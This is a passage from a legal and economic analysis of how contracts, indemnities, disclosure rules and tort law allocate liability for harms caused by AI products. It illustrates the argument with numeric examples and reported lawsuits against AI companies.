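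Neither authority helps the deployer in the running example. The deployer wants to recover money it paid for damage to a neighbour's property, but section 18 covers only injuries to people. The New Jersey court accepted that parties with roughly equal bargaining power could freely agree to limit warranties. The Restatement defines a product mainly as something tangible, so a person harmed by a chatbot may first have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product.

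### Take-it-or-leave-it terms for AI

In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, computer scientist Lance Fortnow and law professor Nancy Kim, both at Illinois Tech, want to extend this protection to AI. They argue that tort and commercial law give buyers a balanced set of default rights, and that companies remove those rights with forms that nobody negotiates and hardly anyone reads. They call this "the contracts trap" and cite an experiment in which over 95% of participants failed to read a contract.

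The main example is OpenAI's terms of use in August 2023. The company provided its services "as is" and limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Users had to take disputes to arbitration and could not join a class action unless they opted out within 30 days. OpenAI could change the terms by posting a new version online, and anyone who kept using the service accepted the change.

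Google had similar terms for its spreadsheet program, with a $200 minimum. Fortnow and Kim think generative AI needs different treatment. A spreadsheet rarely gets a sum wrong, whereas ChatGPT creates its own content and, as OpenAI acknowledged in its terms, often makes mistakes. So the same clause moves much more risk to chatbot users.

They make three proposals:

- Product liability law should cover all AI systems, whether or not they are tangible.
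- The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that American states have largely adopted, should apply to AI products and, where appropriate, to AI services.
- Courts should stop enforcing take-it-or-leave-it terms for AI products, apart from those that license the software and say how customers may use it.

The last proposal would apply until legislatures pass specific rules for AI. It is well founded for consumers, because people can't demand compensation for a risk they have never read about. But many businesses accept the same kind of form. As worded, the proposal would free a bank from a liability cap that its lawyers had studied and its managers had accepted in return for a lower price. Someone would also have to pay for the extra liability on free products, so developers might withdraw them or start charging.

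### How often AI contracts limit liability

Limits on liability are easy to find, but good figures on how common they are in AI contracts are scarce. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lists them at 252 of 343 platforms, or 73%. That figure can't be used as a rate for AI because the sample also includes airlines, banks, and dating and shopping services. The site also doesn't explain its method, and some of the clauses it lists, such as duties to follow export controls, don't limit liability.

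*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) is the first large empirical study of the terms for widely available generative AI tools. It found that, despite what prominent providers say in public, the terms do not indemnify ordinary users against copyright claims. Many also limit access to the courts. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) compares 20 standard contracts for customers in Britain and the rest of Europe from American, European and Chinese providers, including their terms on the provider's liability.

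Studies of standard forms can't show how often customers got the terms changed. That requires signed contracts, which are usually confidential. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) compared 880 vendors' forms and 117 customers' forms with 289 negotiated agreements, all supplied by the contract-data company TermScout, and used the negotiated agreements to judge what the market accepts. But the sample isn't specific to AI and predates ChatGPT, and the number of negotiated agreements doesn't show what share of all buyers negotiated.

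The best evidence on negotiation comes from lawyers' experience. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene of the law firm Goodwin describe three levels of service from developers of language models. Individuals and small businesses get a standard form, larger businesses can buy an enterprise version, and only the largest customers negotiate. Customers who pay more get higher liability caps. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* also describes vendors setting terms that often favour themselves.

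This market prices some risks, as the Coasean argument predicts. A customer that wants more protection can pay for it. But a customer that thinks the risk is a fifth of its real size will keep the cheaper version.

The effect on safety can be large. Suppose the deployer pays the developer $1 million a year and the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. If the neighbour collects from the deployer, an untested model costs the developer, on average, 5% of $1 million, or $50,000 a year. Spending $2 million on testing would reduce that to $10,000, saving the developer only $40,000 a year.

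### What makes a buyer sophisticated

Courts and scholars often trust businesses to look after themselves. Schwartz and Scott use a threshold of five employees to decide which ones can. English law looks more closely at the particular deal. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, judges deciding whether a disclaimer is reasonable consider the parties' bargaining strength and whether the customer knew, or should have known, about the term.

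A customer can understand a contract term while knowing very little about the risk it covers. A hospital's lawyers will understand that a cap limits recovery to a year's fees. But to judge whether the cap is a good deal, the hospital also needs to know how often the model misses a tumour, and the developer may be the only one with that data.

Size helps if the buyer uses it to get information. A large bank can hire engineers to test a model on the bank's own kind of work, or refuse to buy without seeing the developer's results. It may then know more about that use than the developer does. But in the running example, the deployer can't see the value of an honest audit because it thinks the waiver will earn it $500,000. The audit would be worth up to $3.5 million a year to the deployer because it would stop the deployer from signing the waiver.

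Private testing is also wasteful if every customer repeats it. If 1,000 deployers each spent $200,000 testing the same model, they would spend $200 million in total. The developer could instead have published its own test results once for all of them.

Each side may also know only part of what determines the risk. The developer knows how often the agent sends bad commands, and the deployer knows whether a factory has a cut-off that would stop them from causing a fire. Classifying the buyer as informed or uninformed overall is therefore not much use. A court could ask instead whether the buyer had enough information to estimate the particular risk it was accepting. A hospital might pass that test for a scheduling tool it had tried out for a year and fail it for a new diagnostic model.

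### Disclosure instead of mandatory liability

One remedy is to give the deployer the missing information. A deployer that knows the risk is 5% will want at least $5 million for the waiver. The developer saves only $3 million by getting one, so they won't agree on a waiver and the developer will run the tests. Disclosure also allows good waivers that a mandatory rule would block, such as one from a deployer with an effective cut-off.

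In theory, sellers may disclose their risks even when no law requires it. Suppose five developers have models with yearly fire risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and deployers assume that a silent developer is average. The average is 3%, so the two safest developers publish their results. The average among the rest is now 4%, so the developer with the 3% risk publishes too. The developer with the 4% risk then publishes for the same reason, and deployers can infer that the one still silent has the 5% risk. Daughety and Reinganum trace this argument to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

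The chain works only if disclosure is cheap and believable and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If publishing is expensive, developers with worse models stay quiet. If deployers haven't thought about fires, a developer's silence won't worry them. These problems are reasons to require disclosure, but a requirement can backfire when the developer can choose whether to look for the information.

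A developer that is allowed to hide bad results can safely run a test. It can publish a good result, and if it hides a bad one, it looks like a firm that never tested. A duty to publish every result removes that option, so some firms will choose not to test. Daughety and Reinganum cite Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994) for this effect. They add that it disappears under strict liability with full compensation, because buyers then don't care about the risk and the seller wants the information to forecast its own costs. A disclosure duty may therefore work best alongside liability.

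California and New York now require some disclosure from frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

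New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers and is due to take effect in January 2027. Because both laws require developers to have and publish a safety framework, a developer can't avoid its duties by not looking for catastrophic risks.

A deployer would still learn little about its chance of a fire. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through means such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The fire in the running example causes $100 million in damage. The law would not require the developer to report how often its model sends bad commands to heating systems. The developer may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes.

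Incident reports don't give deployers the information they lack. Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office keeps the reports out of public records and publishes only anonymous, combined information once a year. New York's deadline is 72 hours, but faster reporting to the state doesn't help a deployer that never sees the report.

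A statute more useful for this purpose would let a business waive its claims only if the developer had first handed over its test results for that kind of use, along with known failures. This would resemble the penalty default described earlier, except that the parties could not agree to skip the disclosure. Small deployers might still need an insurer or an independent tester to interpret the results. If the developer had no results for an unusual use, the waiver would be invalid and the developer would bear the loss.

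Even full disclosure at the time of sale cannot cover what the developer learns later. Suppose the agent passes its tests, 1,000 deployers install it, and reports then show that a software update causes fires. Daughety and Reinganum, drawing on work by Kathryn Spier, explain that a seller with no liability has no incentive to warn customers who have already paid. Either strict liability or a duty to warn after the sale would create that incentive, provided the harm was large enough to justify the cost of the warning. If the deployers had waived every claim when they bought the agent, the developer could withhold the reports and owe them nothing for later fires.

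## Harm to people who never signed the contract

Those deployers agreed to give up their claims and presumably paid less for the agent in return. Their neighbours made no such agreement, so neither the waiver nor any disclaimer the factory owner accepted affects a neighbour's tort claim.

In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of the dead and injured filed seven suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI supplied a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT and negligently failed to tell the authorities about the shooter, whose account had been flagged for planning gun violence. Newsday (2026) describes one of these suits as among the first of dozens that families are planning.

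A widow in Florida is suing OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow also argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

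These are disputes about tort law, and the families could lose them even if no contract is involved. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence claims will depend on whether the chatbot caused the harm.

### Why the split between the firms drops out

Even when a contract cannot alter the neighbour's claim, it can change the neighbour's risk of a fire by affecting whether the developer runs the tests. To see when it does, let L be the total that injured people can collect from the two firms, which may be less than the harm they suffer. As before, s is spending on safety and r(s) is the resulting chance of harm. The agent is worth V to the deployer, who pays the developer a fee f. Under the contract, the developer bears a share a of whatever the firms pay out.

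- The developer expects to make f − s − a × r(s)L.
- The deployer expects to make V − f − (1 − a) × r(s)L.
- Together they expect to make V − s − r(s)L.

The fee f and the share a both cancel out of the last line. If the firms can bargain, they will choose the safety spending s that minimizes s + r(s)L, because that leaves the most money to divide. An indemnity changes a, and the firms can adjust f to compensate.

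Suppose the contract leaves the developer with only 10% of each loss. Testing cuts the risk of fire by four percentage points, which saves the developer $400,000 a year. The tests cost $2 million, so the developer won't pay for them on its own. But they save the deployer $3.6 million, so it can pay the developer anything between $1.6 million and $3.6 million to run them, and both come out ahead.

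The total matters a great deal, though:

| Total the injured can collect (L) | Firms' yearly cost without tests | Firms' yearly cost with tests | Do they test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $2m | No |
| $40m | $2m | $2.4m | No |
| $100m | $5m | $3m | Yes |

The tests save the firms 4% of L, so they are worth buying only if L is above $50 million. If L is $40 million, the firms won't test the model, however they divide the loss between them. A law that voids indemnities would change which firm pays the $40 million, but the neighbour would still face the same 5% risk.

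Economists worked out much of this for employers and employees. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, asks why it should matter which of them the law makes liable if they can reallocate the cost by agreement. According to the literature, it matters little when both can pay and bargaining costs are low. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, explains that if the employee can pay any judgment in full, the two can reproduce the financial effect of either rule by promising to reimburse each other. If the employee can't, making the employer liable too increases what the victim receives, and no agreement between employer and employee can undo that increase.

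Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, prove a similar result for products, such as a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbour's eye. If the mower's owner can pay for the injury, holding only the owner liable is enough to make the owner mow carefully, pay extra for a safer mower, and buy a mower only if it is worth its full cost, including expected injuries.

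Whether the neighbour can sue also affects whether the firms use the agent at all. Suppose the heating agent is worth $2.5 million a year to the deployer and costs nothing to supply apart from the tests. If the neighbour can't sue, the firms will use an untested agent and gain $2.5 million, while the neighbour's expected loss is $5 million. If the neighbour can collect in full, the cheapest way to run the agent costs $3 million, so the firms won't use it.

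The most important rule to make mandatory is therefore that somebody must compensate the injured in full. With that rule in place, a ban on indemnities adds little to safety when both firms are solvent and informed, and it can do harm. In the earlier temperature cut-off example, the ban wasted $1.5 million a year. The best defence of a general ban is that a legislature can't tell in advance which deployers are solvent and informed, and courts would find a simple ban easier to apply than a test with exceptions.

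### What the result assumes

Both firms must be able to pay, and many deployers can't. Both must also understand the risk and be able to tell whether the tests took place. If only one can, the contract must leave the loss with that firm. The deployer in the previous section mistook a 5% risk for a 1% risk and sold a waiver that ended the testing. The mistake harmed the deployer and also raised its neighbour's chance of a fire from 1% to 5%. Banning the waiver would have protected both.

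Compensation doesn't make the neighbour indifferent to the higher risk, because money can replace a warehouse but not a life. A court's award for a death may be well below what the victim would have paid to avoid the danger. In that case L is smaller than the harm, even if the firms pay every judgment.

Bargaining must also be worth the expense. Sykes points out that two parties may not bother to negotiate over a harm that is unlikely or small relative to the value of their relationship. Enforcing an indemnity also costs money, and Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely use their right to recover from employees. Two companies have much more reason to go to court over $50 million, but a small loss may stay with whichever firm the victim happens to sue.

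The victim must be able to collect the whole sum. Many American states make this easier through joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any one wrongdoer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, explains the rule to its participants with a $100,000 loss for which a deployer is 20% at fault and a user 80%. Only the deployer has money, so the victim collects the full $100,000 from the deployer. If the victim were 10% at fault, that amount would fall to $90,000.

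The rule also makes suing easier. Kraakman notes that an outsider may find it extremely expensive to work out which of a company's employees caused an injury. A neighbour has the same difficulty telling a faulty model from faulty software built around it. If each firm is liable for the full amount, the neighbour can leave the firms to settle that question. This helps most under strict liability, because in a negligence case the neighbour must still show that somebody was careless.

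Negligence can produce the same level of testing as strict liability. If a court would treat skipping the tests as careless, the firms face $5 million a year in expected claims if they skip them and pay $2 million if they run them. They therefore test, and the neighbour bears the remaining $1 million of expected harm. But if the court doesn't notice that tests are missing, it will set L at zero for a careless firm as well as a careful one.

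A defence available to every firm in the chain would have the same effect. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removed one such defence by barring defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

Finally, everyone whose precautions matter must take part in the bargain. This condition may not hold when AI agents from several companies interact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that their collective behaviour can cause harm that no contract covers, in which case any remedy for an outsider must come from the common law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has left open how an earlier contract would affect liability in such a case. Two firms that have never dealt with each other also have no price to adjust, so how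 a court divides the loss between them could change how careful each is.

### A polluter's indemnity

American environmental law treats a claim separately from an agreement to indemnify the party facing it. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA) makes several groups pay for cleaning up hazardous waste, including the present owner of a site, whoever owned or ran it when the waste was dumped, and companies that arranged for the disposal.

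Section 107(e) of the Act provides that no indemnity or similar agreement can transfer liability from a responsible person to anyone else. It also provides that the subsection does not bar agreements to insure or indemnify a party against that liability.

Suppose a chemical company sells a polluted site and promises to reimburse the buyer for any cleanup. The government spends $10 million cleaning it up and bills the buyer, as the current owner. The buyer must pay, and can then claim the money from the chemical company. If the chemical company has gone bankrupt, the buyer bears the loss and the government keeps the payment.

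Not every court has read the section this way. *CERCLA Does Not Invalidate Contractual Allocations of Liability* (Conrad, 1992) called the section's language plainly contradictory because one sentence seems to invalidate indemnities and the other seems to save them. *Indemnification agreements under CERCLA* (Miller) found that most courts had enforced such agreements but that several had recently refused. Miller reads the section to mean that companies can't transfer their liability but can transfer the responsibility to pay. JD Supra describes much the same understanding but adds that the effect on private parties suing to recover their own cleanup costs was less clear.

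The Act also limits a company's ability to blame a business partner. A defendant can escape liability if a third party alone caused the pollution and the defendant took due care, but generally not if the third party acted in connection with a contract with the defendant. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from avoiding the neighbour's claim by blaming its deployer's mistakes.

CERCLA is a limited precedent because it covers cleanup costs and damage to natural resources. A neighbour made ill by the waste would have to bring an ordinary tort claim.

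### Rocket launches and compulsory waivers

The law on commercial space launches goes further and requires participants to waive claims against one another. Under section 50914 of title 51 of the U.S. Code, a launch licence must contain reciprocal waivers in which the launch company, its customers and their contractors each agree to take responsibility for their own property losses and for injuries to their own employees. The detailed rule, in eCFR's *Reciprocal waiver of claims requirements*, applies "regardless of fault" but not to wilful misconduct.

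Bystanders have separate protection. The launch company must carry insurance, or show that it has the money, to cover the largest probable loss from third-party claims for death, injury or property damage. The Secretary of Transportation sets the amount, up to $500 million or the most the world insurance market offers at reasonable cost, whichever is less. The policy must also cover the company's customers and contractors, so that it can pay a bystander who sues one of them.

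Suppose a rocket goes off course and destroys a customer's $200 million satellite and a $1 million house. The insurance pays for the house. The customer bears the loss of the satellite, even if the launch company was careless, but not if its misconduct was wilful. The customer can insure the satellite or choose a more reliable rocket, while the homeowner had no say in the launch.

An employee hurt by another company's mistake may never have signed a waiver, so the regulation makes their employer indemnify the other companies. The employee can still sue, but the employer ends up paying.

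These waivers probably save a good deal of money. Without them, each company in a ten-company launch would need insurance against claims from the other nine. Many AI products also combine parts from several suppliers, so similar waivers might save money there too.

If the developer and the deployer waived all claims against each other and shared a policy for the neighbour's benefit, they would pay for safety testing only if the insurer lowered the premium enough in return. Launch law doesn't rely on premiums alone, because the launch company also needs a government licence or permit. An AI law that copied the waivers and the insurance but required no safety review would be weaker than launch law.

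### Relatives and the terms a user accepted

When a user dies, the relatives who sue may never have seen the terms of use. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI in California. Carrier Management (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI's response relied partly on its contract with the family's son, Adam. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company cited terms that forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards, and limit OpenAI's liability. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that Adam had used the chatbot in the way it was programmed to work.

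American law usually recognises two claims after a death. The dead person's own claim passes to the estate, and a valid waiver can defeat it. Relatives can also claim for their own losses, such as lost financial support. In some states the relatives' claim is independent of the dead person's, but in others they can sue only if the dead person could have, so a waiver may bind relatives who never agreed to it. Minors can cancel most contracts, which gives parents another argument against a waiver their child accepted.

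Whether a user's contract limits claims by relatives affects a company's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a safeguard costs a chatbot company $1 million a year and prevents one death for which a court would award the relatives $5 million. If the relatives can sue, the company saves $4 million by installing it. If the user paid $20 a month and the terms limit all claims to a year's fees, the company would owe only $240, and the safeguard would cost far more than it saved.

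The argument for binding relatives to a waiver is reasonable, but it depends on the user having understood the risk and weighed the family's interests. An adult who takes up a dangerous sport may want the lower price that comes with a waiver. If relatives can sue anyway, the waiver protects the seller least in the most expensive accidents, and the seller will charge more. The argument has little force when the user is a child, or an adult who clicked through a chatbot's terms to get help with an essay.

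Some companies have asked instead that relatives take their claims to private arbitration. This changes who decides the case and can also make suing less attractive. C.A. Goldberg's *Discord is trying to force arbitration for the death of a child*, written by the parents' lawyers, describes a case in which the messaging company Discord relies on terms accepted by a 13-year-old who later died.

The same article describes a suit against Disney by the husband of a doctor who died of an allergic reaction at one of its restaurants. Disney argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he opened an account with its streaming service, but withdrew the argument after a public backlash. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a bystander. The neighbour in the running example might well have opened an account with the developer's chatbot years before the fire. A legislature that wants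 to protect bystanders should provide that terms accepted for one product don't cover harm caused by another.

Early rulings have let families' lawsuits over chatbots continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a suit against the chatbot maker Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide to proceed, including the wrongful-death claim. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the decision the first of its kind. In Texas, a child's claims against the same company returned to court after an arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover them, according to *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

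### Bystanders who lose only money

Some bystanders have no legal claim, whatever the contract says. Suppose the fire does $40 million of damage to the neighbour's building and closes the street for a month, costing undamaged shops $60 million in sales. The total harm is still $100 million, but the shops have lost only money, and courts usually reject claims for purely financial losses, even from people who had no chance to protect themselves by contract.

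L is then $40 million, so testing saves the firms $1.6 million a year and they won't pay $2 million for it. Making developer liability impossible to waive or banning indemnities would not help, since either rule would only change how the firms divide the same $40 million.

Courts keep the limit partly because they fear endless claims, as the court did in *East River*, and partly because some of the loss is somebody else's gain. If half of the missing customers shop in the next street, the town as a whole loses perhaps $30 million in trade, which brings the total harm to $70 million. Testing would prevent $2.8 million of that harm a year, which is still more than the tests cost.

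A legislature can change the rule for particular risks. CERCLA makes owners and operators of vessels liable for the costs it covers even if the claimant's property suffered no physical damage. A similar rule for AI could cover agents that handle payments or run power grids, where a failure might cost thousands of businesses money without damaging any property. The rule would need to limit who could claim, perhaps to people whom the failure affected directly.

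### Losses too small to sue over

A harm can also be large in total but too small for any one victim to pursue. Suppose a faulty agent costs a million households $100 each. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $100. If one household in ten collects, perhaps through a class action, the firms pay $10 million for $100 million of harm. If the odds and the price of testing are the same as for the fire, testing saves the firms $400,000 a year, which is less than its price, so they skip it.

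Victims may not know they have a claim. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. They add that claims become harder to bring when the victims live in different jurisdictions. Some harms, such as election interference, don't fit tort law because they may not injure any identifiable person or damage any property.

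Public authorities can fill part of this gap, because a state can sue without each resident having to find a lawyer, and a user's waiver generally doesn't bind it. On 14 October 2026, eight American states, including Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the allegations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta.

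A penalty affects the firms' decision about testing in the same way as damages. If households collect $10 million and the state adds a penalty of $90 million, the firms face the full $100 million and will run the tests. The penalty doesn't help the households after the harm unless the state passes the money on. A penalty that depends on an official deciding to sue is also less certain than a right to compensation. If the firms expect the state to act only one time in three, the average penalty is $30 million and L is $40 million, which is too little to make the tests worth buying.

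## Deployers too poor to pay for the harm they cause

A penalty has little effect on a firm that can't pay it, even when the penalty is certain to follow a fire. So far the deployer in the running example has had $100 million to lose, but a start-up that builds a product on another company's model may own little more than some software and a few months' cash. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning its assets and insurance fall short of the harm it may cause.

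Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm treats any liability greater than its assets as if it were equal to them. A firm with $30,000, for example, has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything it has.

### What a $10 million deployer will pay for

Suppose the deployer is worth $10 million, has no insurance and is the only firm the neighbour can sue. A fire would cost the deployer $10 million, and the neighbour would not be compensated for the other $90 million. Testing reduces the deployer's expected loss from $500,000 a year to $100,000, so the deployer will pay at most $400,000 for it. Because the tests cost $2 million, nobody buys them.

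The deployer will also use an agent that does more harm than good. If the agent earns it $1 million a year, the deployer gains an average of $500,000 a year after its share of fire losses, while its neighbour bears an average of $4.5 million a year in uncompensated losses. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

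The problem is milder under negligence. If a court regards the tests as reasonable care, a deployer that buys them escapes liability, so the tests save it 5% of its assets a year. Under strict liability, it still pays for the fires that happen despite the tests, so they save it only 4%. A deployer would therefore buy the tests if it had at least $40 million under negligence, or at least $50 million under strict liability. A deployer with $10 million would not buy them under either rule.

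### A direct claim against the developer

Now suppose the neighbour can also sue a solvent developer for the full amount, and the deployer has promised to indemnify the developer in full. That promise is worth at most $10 million. After a fire, the developer pays the neighbour $100 million, recovers $10 million and bears the remaining $90 million. Testing saves the developer 4% of $90 million, or $3.6 million a year, so it pays for the tests itself.

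The direct claim raises the total that the neighbour can collect from the two firms, whereas the indemnity only divides it, and a poor deployer can't take on much of it. The division changes as the deployer gets richer:

| Deployer's assets | Testing saves the deployer | Testing saves the developer | Will the developer pay for the tests alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.4m | $3.6m | Yes |
| $40m | $1.6m | $2.4m | Yes |
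| $60m | $2.4m | $1.6m | No |
| $100m | $4m | $0 | No |

A ban on indemnities therefore doesn't increase testing where the deployer is poorest. It could matter in the last two rows, where the developer won't test unless the deployer contributes, but only if the deployer misjudges the risk or can't check the developer's work.

So a legislature worried about deployers with little money should first make sure that injured people can sue the developer. English law may not always allow this, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doubts that developers owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose model. Without such a duty, a neighbour harmed by one of these uses could recover only from the deployer's $10 million, whatever the supply contract says about indemnities.

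Banning the indemnity can even make things worse, as in the earlier example of the temperature cut-off, because it may leave the deployer with nothing at stake. With even $10 million at stake, the deployer would maintain the cut-off if spending $50,000 a year on it reduced a tested model's risk from 1% to 0.2%, because its expected losses would fall by $80,000 a year.

### Customer first, manufacturer for the rest

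In the first row of the table, the deployer loses its $10 million and the developer covers the other $90 million. This division matches a rule that Hay and Spier recommend for customers who can't pay for the harm they do to others. Under the rule, which they call residual manufacturer liability, the customer pays up to the limit of its assets and the manufacturer pays the rest.

In their model, a customer can see how safe a product is before buying it, but the manufacturer can't see how carefully the customer uses it afterwards. Making the customer pay for harm first therefore keeps the customer as careful as their limited wealth allows. Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall gives it a reason to design a safer product. It also raises the price to reflect the expected harm, so people who would gain little from a dangerous product stop buying it.

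Hay and Spier show that this rule can work badly when customers differ. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of customers do no harm with it and value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01, do $300 of harm each and can't pay for any of that harm. If the manufacturer isn't liable, everyone buys at $10, and the harmless customers gain $2.99 each. Even the sales to harmful customers produce a net gain of one cent each, because production and harm together cost $310.

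If the manufacturer must pay for the harm, its average cost is $13, a cent more than the harmless customers will pay. They leave, and the price rises to $310. Only the harmful 1% still buy, and the benefit to society shrinks to a penny on each of those sales.

The example uses extreme numbers and depends on the manufacturer charging everyone the same price. When a developer can't tell its customers apart, the danger is greatest if the riskiest customers are also the most eager to buy.

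Customers can also differ in how much they own. If a developer charges them all the same price, a solvent customer pays for the harm it causes and also contributes to the harm caused by insolvent ones. Rival developers can win its business with an even safer model whose price includes no charge for insolvent customers. To keep insolvent customers from buying that model too, developers must spend more on safety than the extra safety is worth. A developer can avoid much of this waste by checking its customers' accounts or insurance certificates. Hay and Spier find that residual liability is better when insolvent customers are common and customer liability is better when they are rare.

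Hay and Spier's model assumes perfect competition between manufacturers and no legal costs, and neither assumption fits frontier AI well. It also includes only one manufacturer in each supply chain, and they leave open how far up the chain liability should reach. Timothy McVeigh made the Oklahoma City bomb from fertiliser and diesel fuel and loaded it into a rented truck, and Hay and Spier ask whether the suppliers of all three should be liable for the 168 deaths. The same question arises for an AI agent's suppliers, such as the company that hosts it.

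### How liability for a richer partner can backfire

American courts have tried making banks liable as the richer partner. Under CERCLA, the hazardous-waste law described earlier, a lender could have to pay to clean up a bankrupt borrower's land. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) found that such liability can make accidents more frequent.

A lender that may have to pay for an accident charges the borrower more for the loan to cover the risk. The extra charge reduces what the borrower keeps if there is no accident, but makes no difference if there is one, because the accident bankrupts the borrower anyway. Avoiding an accident is therefore less profitable, so the borrower takes less care.

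The same thing can happen between a developer and a deployer. Suppose the $10 million deployer can cut the risk of fire from 5% to 1% by paying someone $380,000 a year to supervise the agent. That cuts its expected loss by $400,000 a year, so it hires the supervisor. Then the law makes the developer liable for the remaining $90 million of any fire, and the developer raises its price by the expected cost, $900,000 a year. The deployer now has only $9.1 million left to lose, so supervision cuts its expected loss by $364,000, less than the supervisor costs. If the developer can't see what goes on at the factory, the deployer drops the supervisor and the risk returns to 5%.

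Partial liability avoids this. If the developer owes at most $40 million of the shortfall, it raises its price by $400,000. The deployer then has $9.6 million at stake, and supervision saves it an expected $384,000, so it keeps the supervisor. The neighbour faces a 1% risk and would recover half the loss, instead of a 5% risk with full compensation. Pitchford concluded that partial lender liability, or an equivalent rule on how much of their own money owners must invest, is most efficient.

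Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, objected that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. If the law required owners to have enough money to pay for an accident, or if the lender could choose a richer owner, compensation and prevention would no longer conflict. Replying to two other comments in 2001, Pitchford accepted that deep pockets and a creditor with bargaining power reduce the perverse effect. Developers often have such bargaining power over small deployers.

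A more important difference is that a developer can test its own model, whereas Pitchford's lender can do nothing about safety itself. The gain from making the developer test probably outweighs some loss of care by the deployer when testing is the main precaution, but Pitchford's warning deserves more weight when most of the danger comes from how the deployer uses the model.

Boyer and Laffont (1994), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, built a fuller model in which a firm without any money of its own borrows from a bank and can make an effort to prevent an accident. The right rule depends on how much the bank knows:

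- A bank that sees both the firm's profits and its precautions should bear the full cost. It then insists on proper care and lends to the right projects.
- A bank that can't see the profits lends too little under full liability, and some worthwhile projects go without money.
- A bank that sees the profits but not the precautions refuses too many loans, and the firms that do get loans still take too little care too often.

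Partial liability works better in both of the last two cases, but sometimes the share of liability needed to induce care is so large that the bank won't lend. The authors suggest adding a subsidy for such projects. Similarly, a fully liable AI developer might refuse to supply small deployers whose products are worth having.

What makes the partner liable also matters. In the Fleet Factors case of 1990, an American appeals court held that a lender could be liable because its part in a borrower's financial management gave it an "ability to influence" how the firm was run. Judge Kravitch expected the ruling to make lenders investigate how their borrowers handled waste. But Boyer and Laffont point out that a bank monitoring a borrower closely may count as an "operator" under the law and so become liable. A developer that was liable only for deployers it supervised would have the same reason not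 to supervise them. A statute could avoid this by making the developer liable because it supplied the model, whether or not it monitors the deployer.

### Moving hazards into small companies

Some deployers are poor because they are new, and others may be deliberately kept poor. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs the heating agent itself, and the neighbour can sue only the firm that runs the agent. The company buys the tests, and its yearly cost is $3 million. If it moves the agent into a subsidiary with $10 million and the courts respect the separation, it can skip the tests and expect to lose $500,000 a year, saving $2.5 million.

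Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for companies handing dangerous work to smaller firms before injury claims arrive. They studied industries whose workers fall ill years after exposure to a hazard, which gives companies time to move the work. They ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules to more small corporations in risky sectors. They estimated the effect at "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small corporations in the whole economy.

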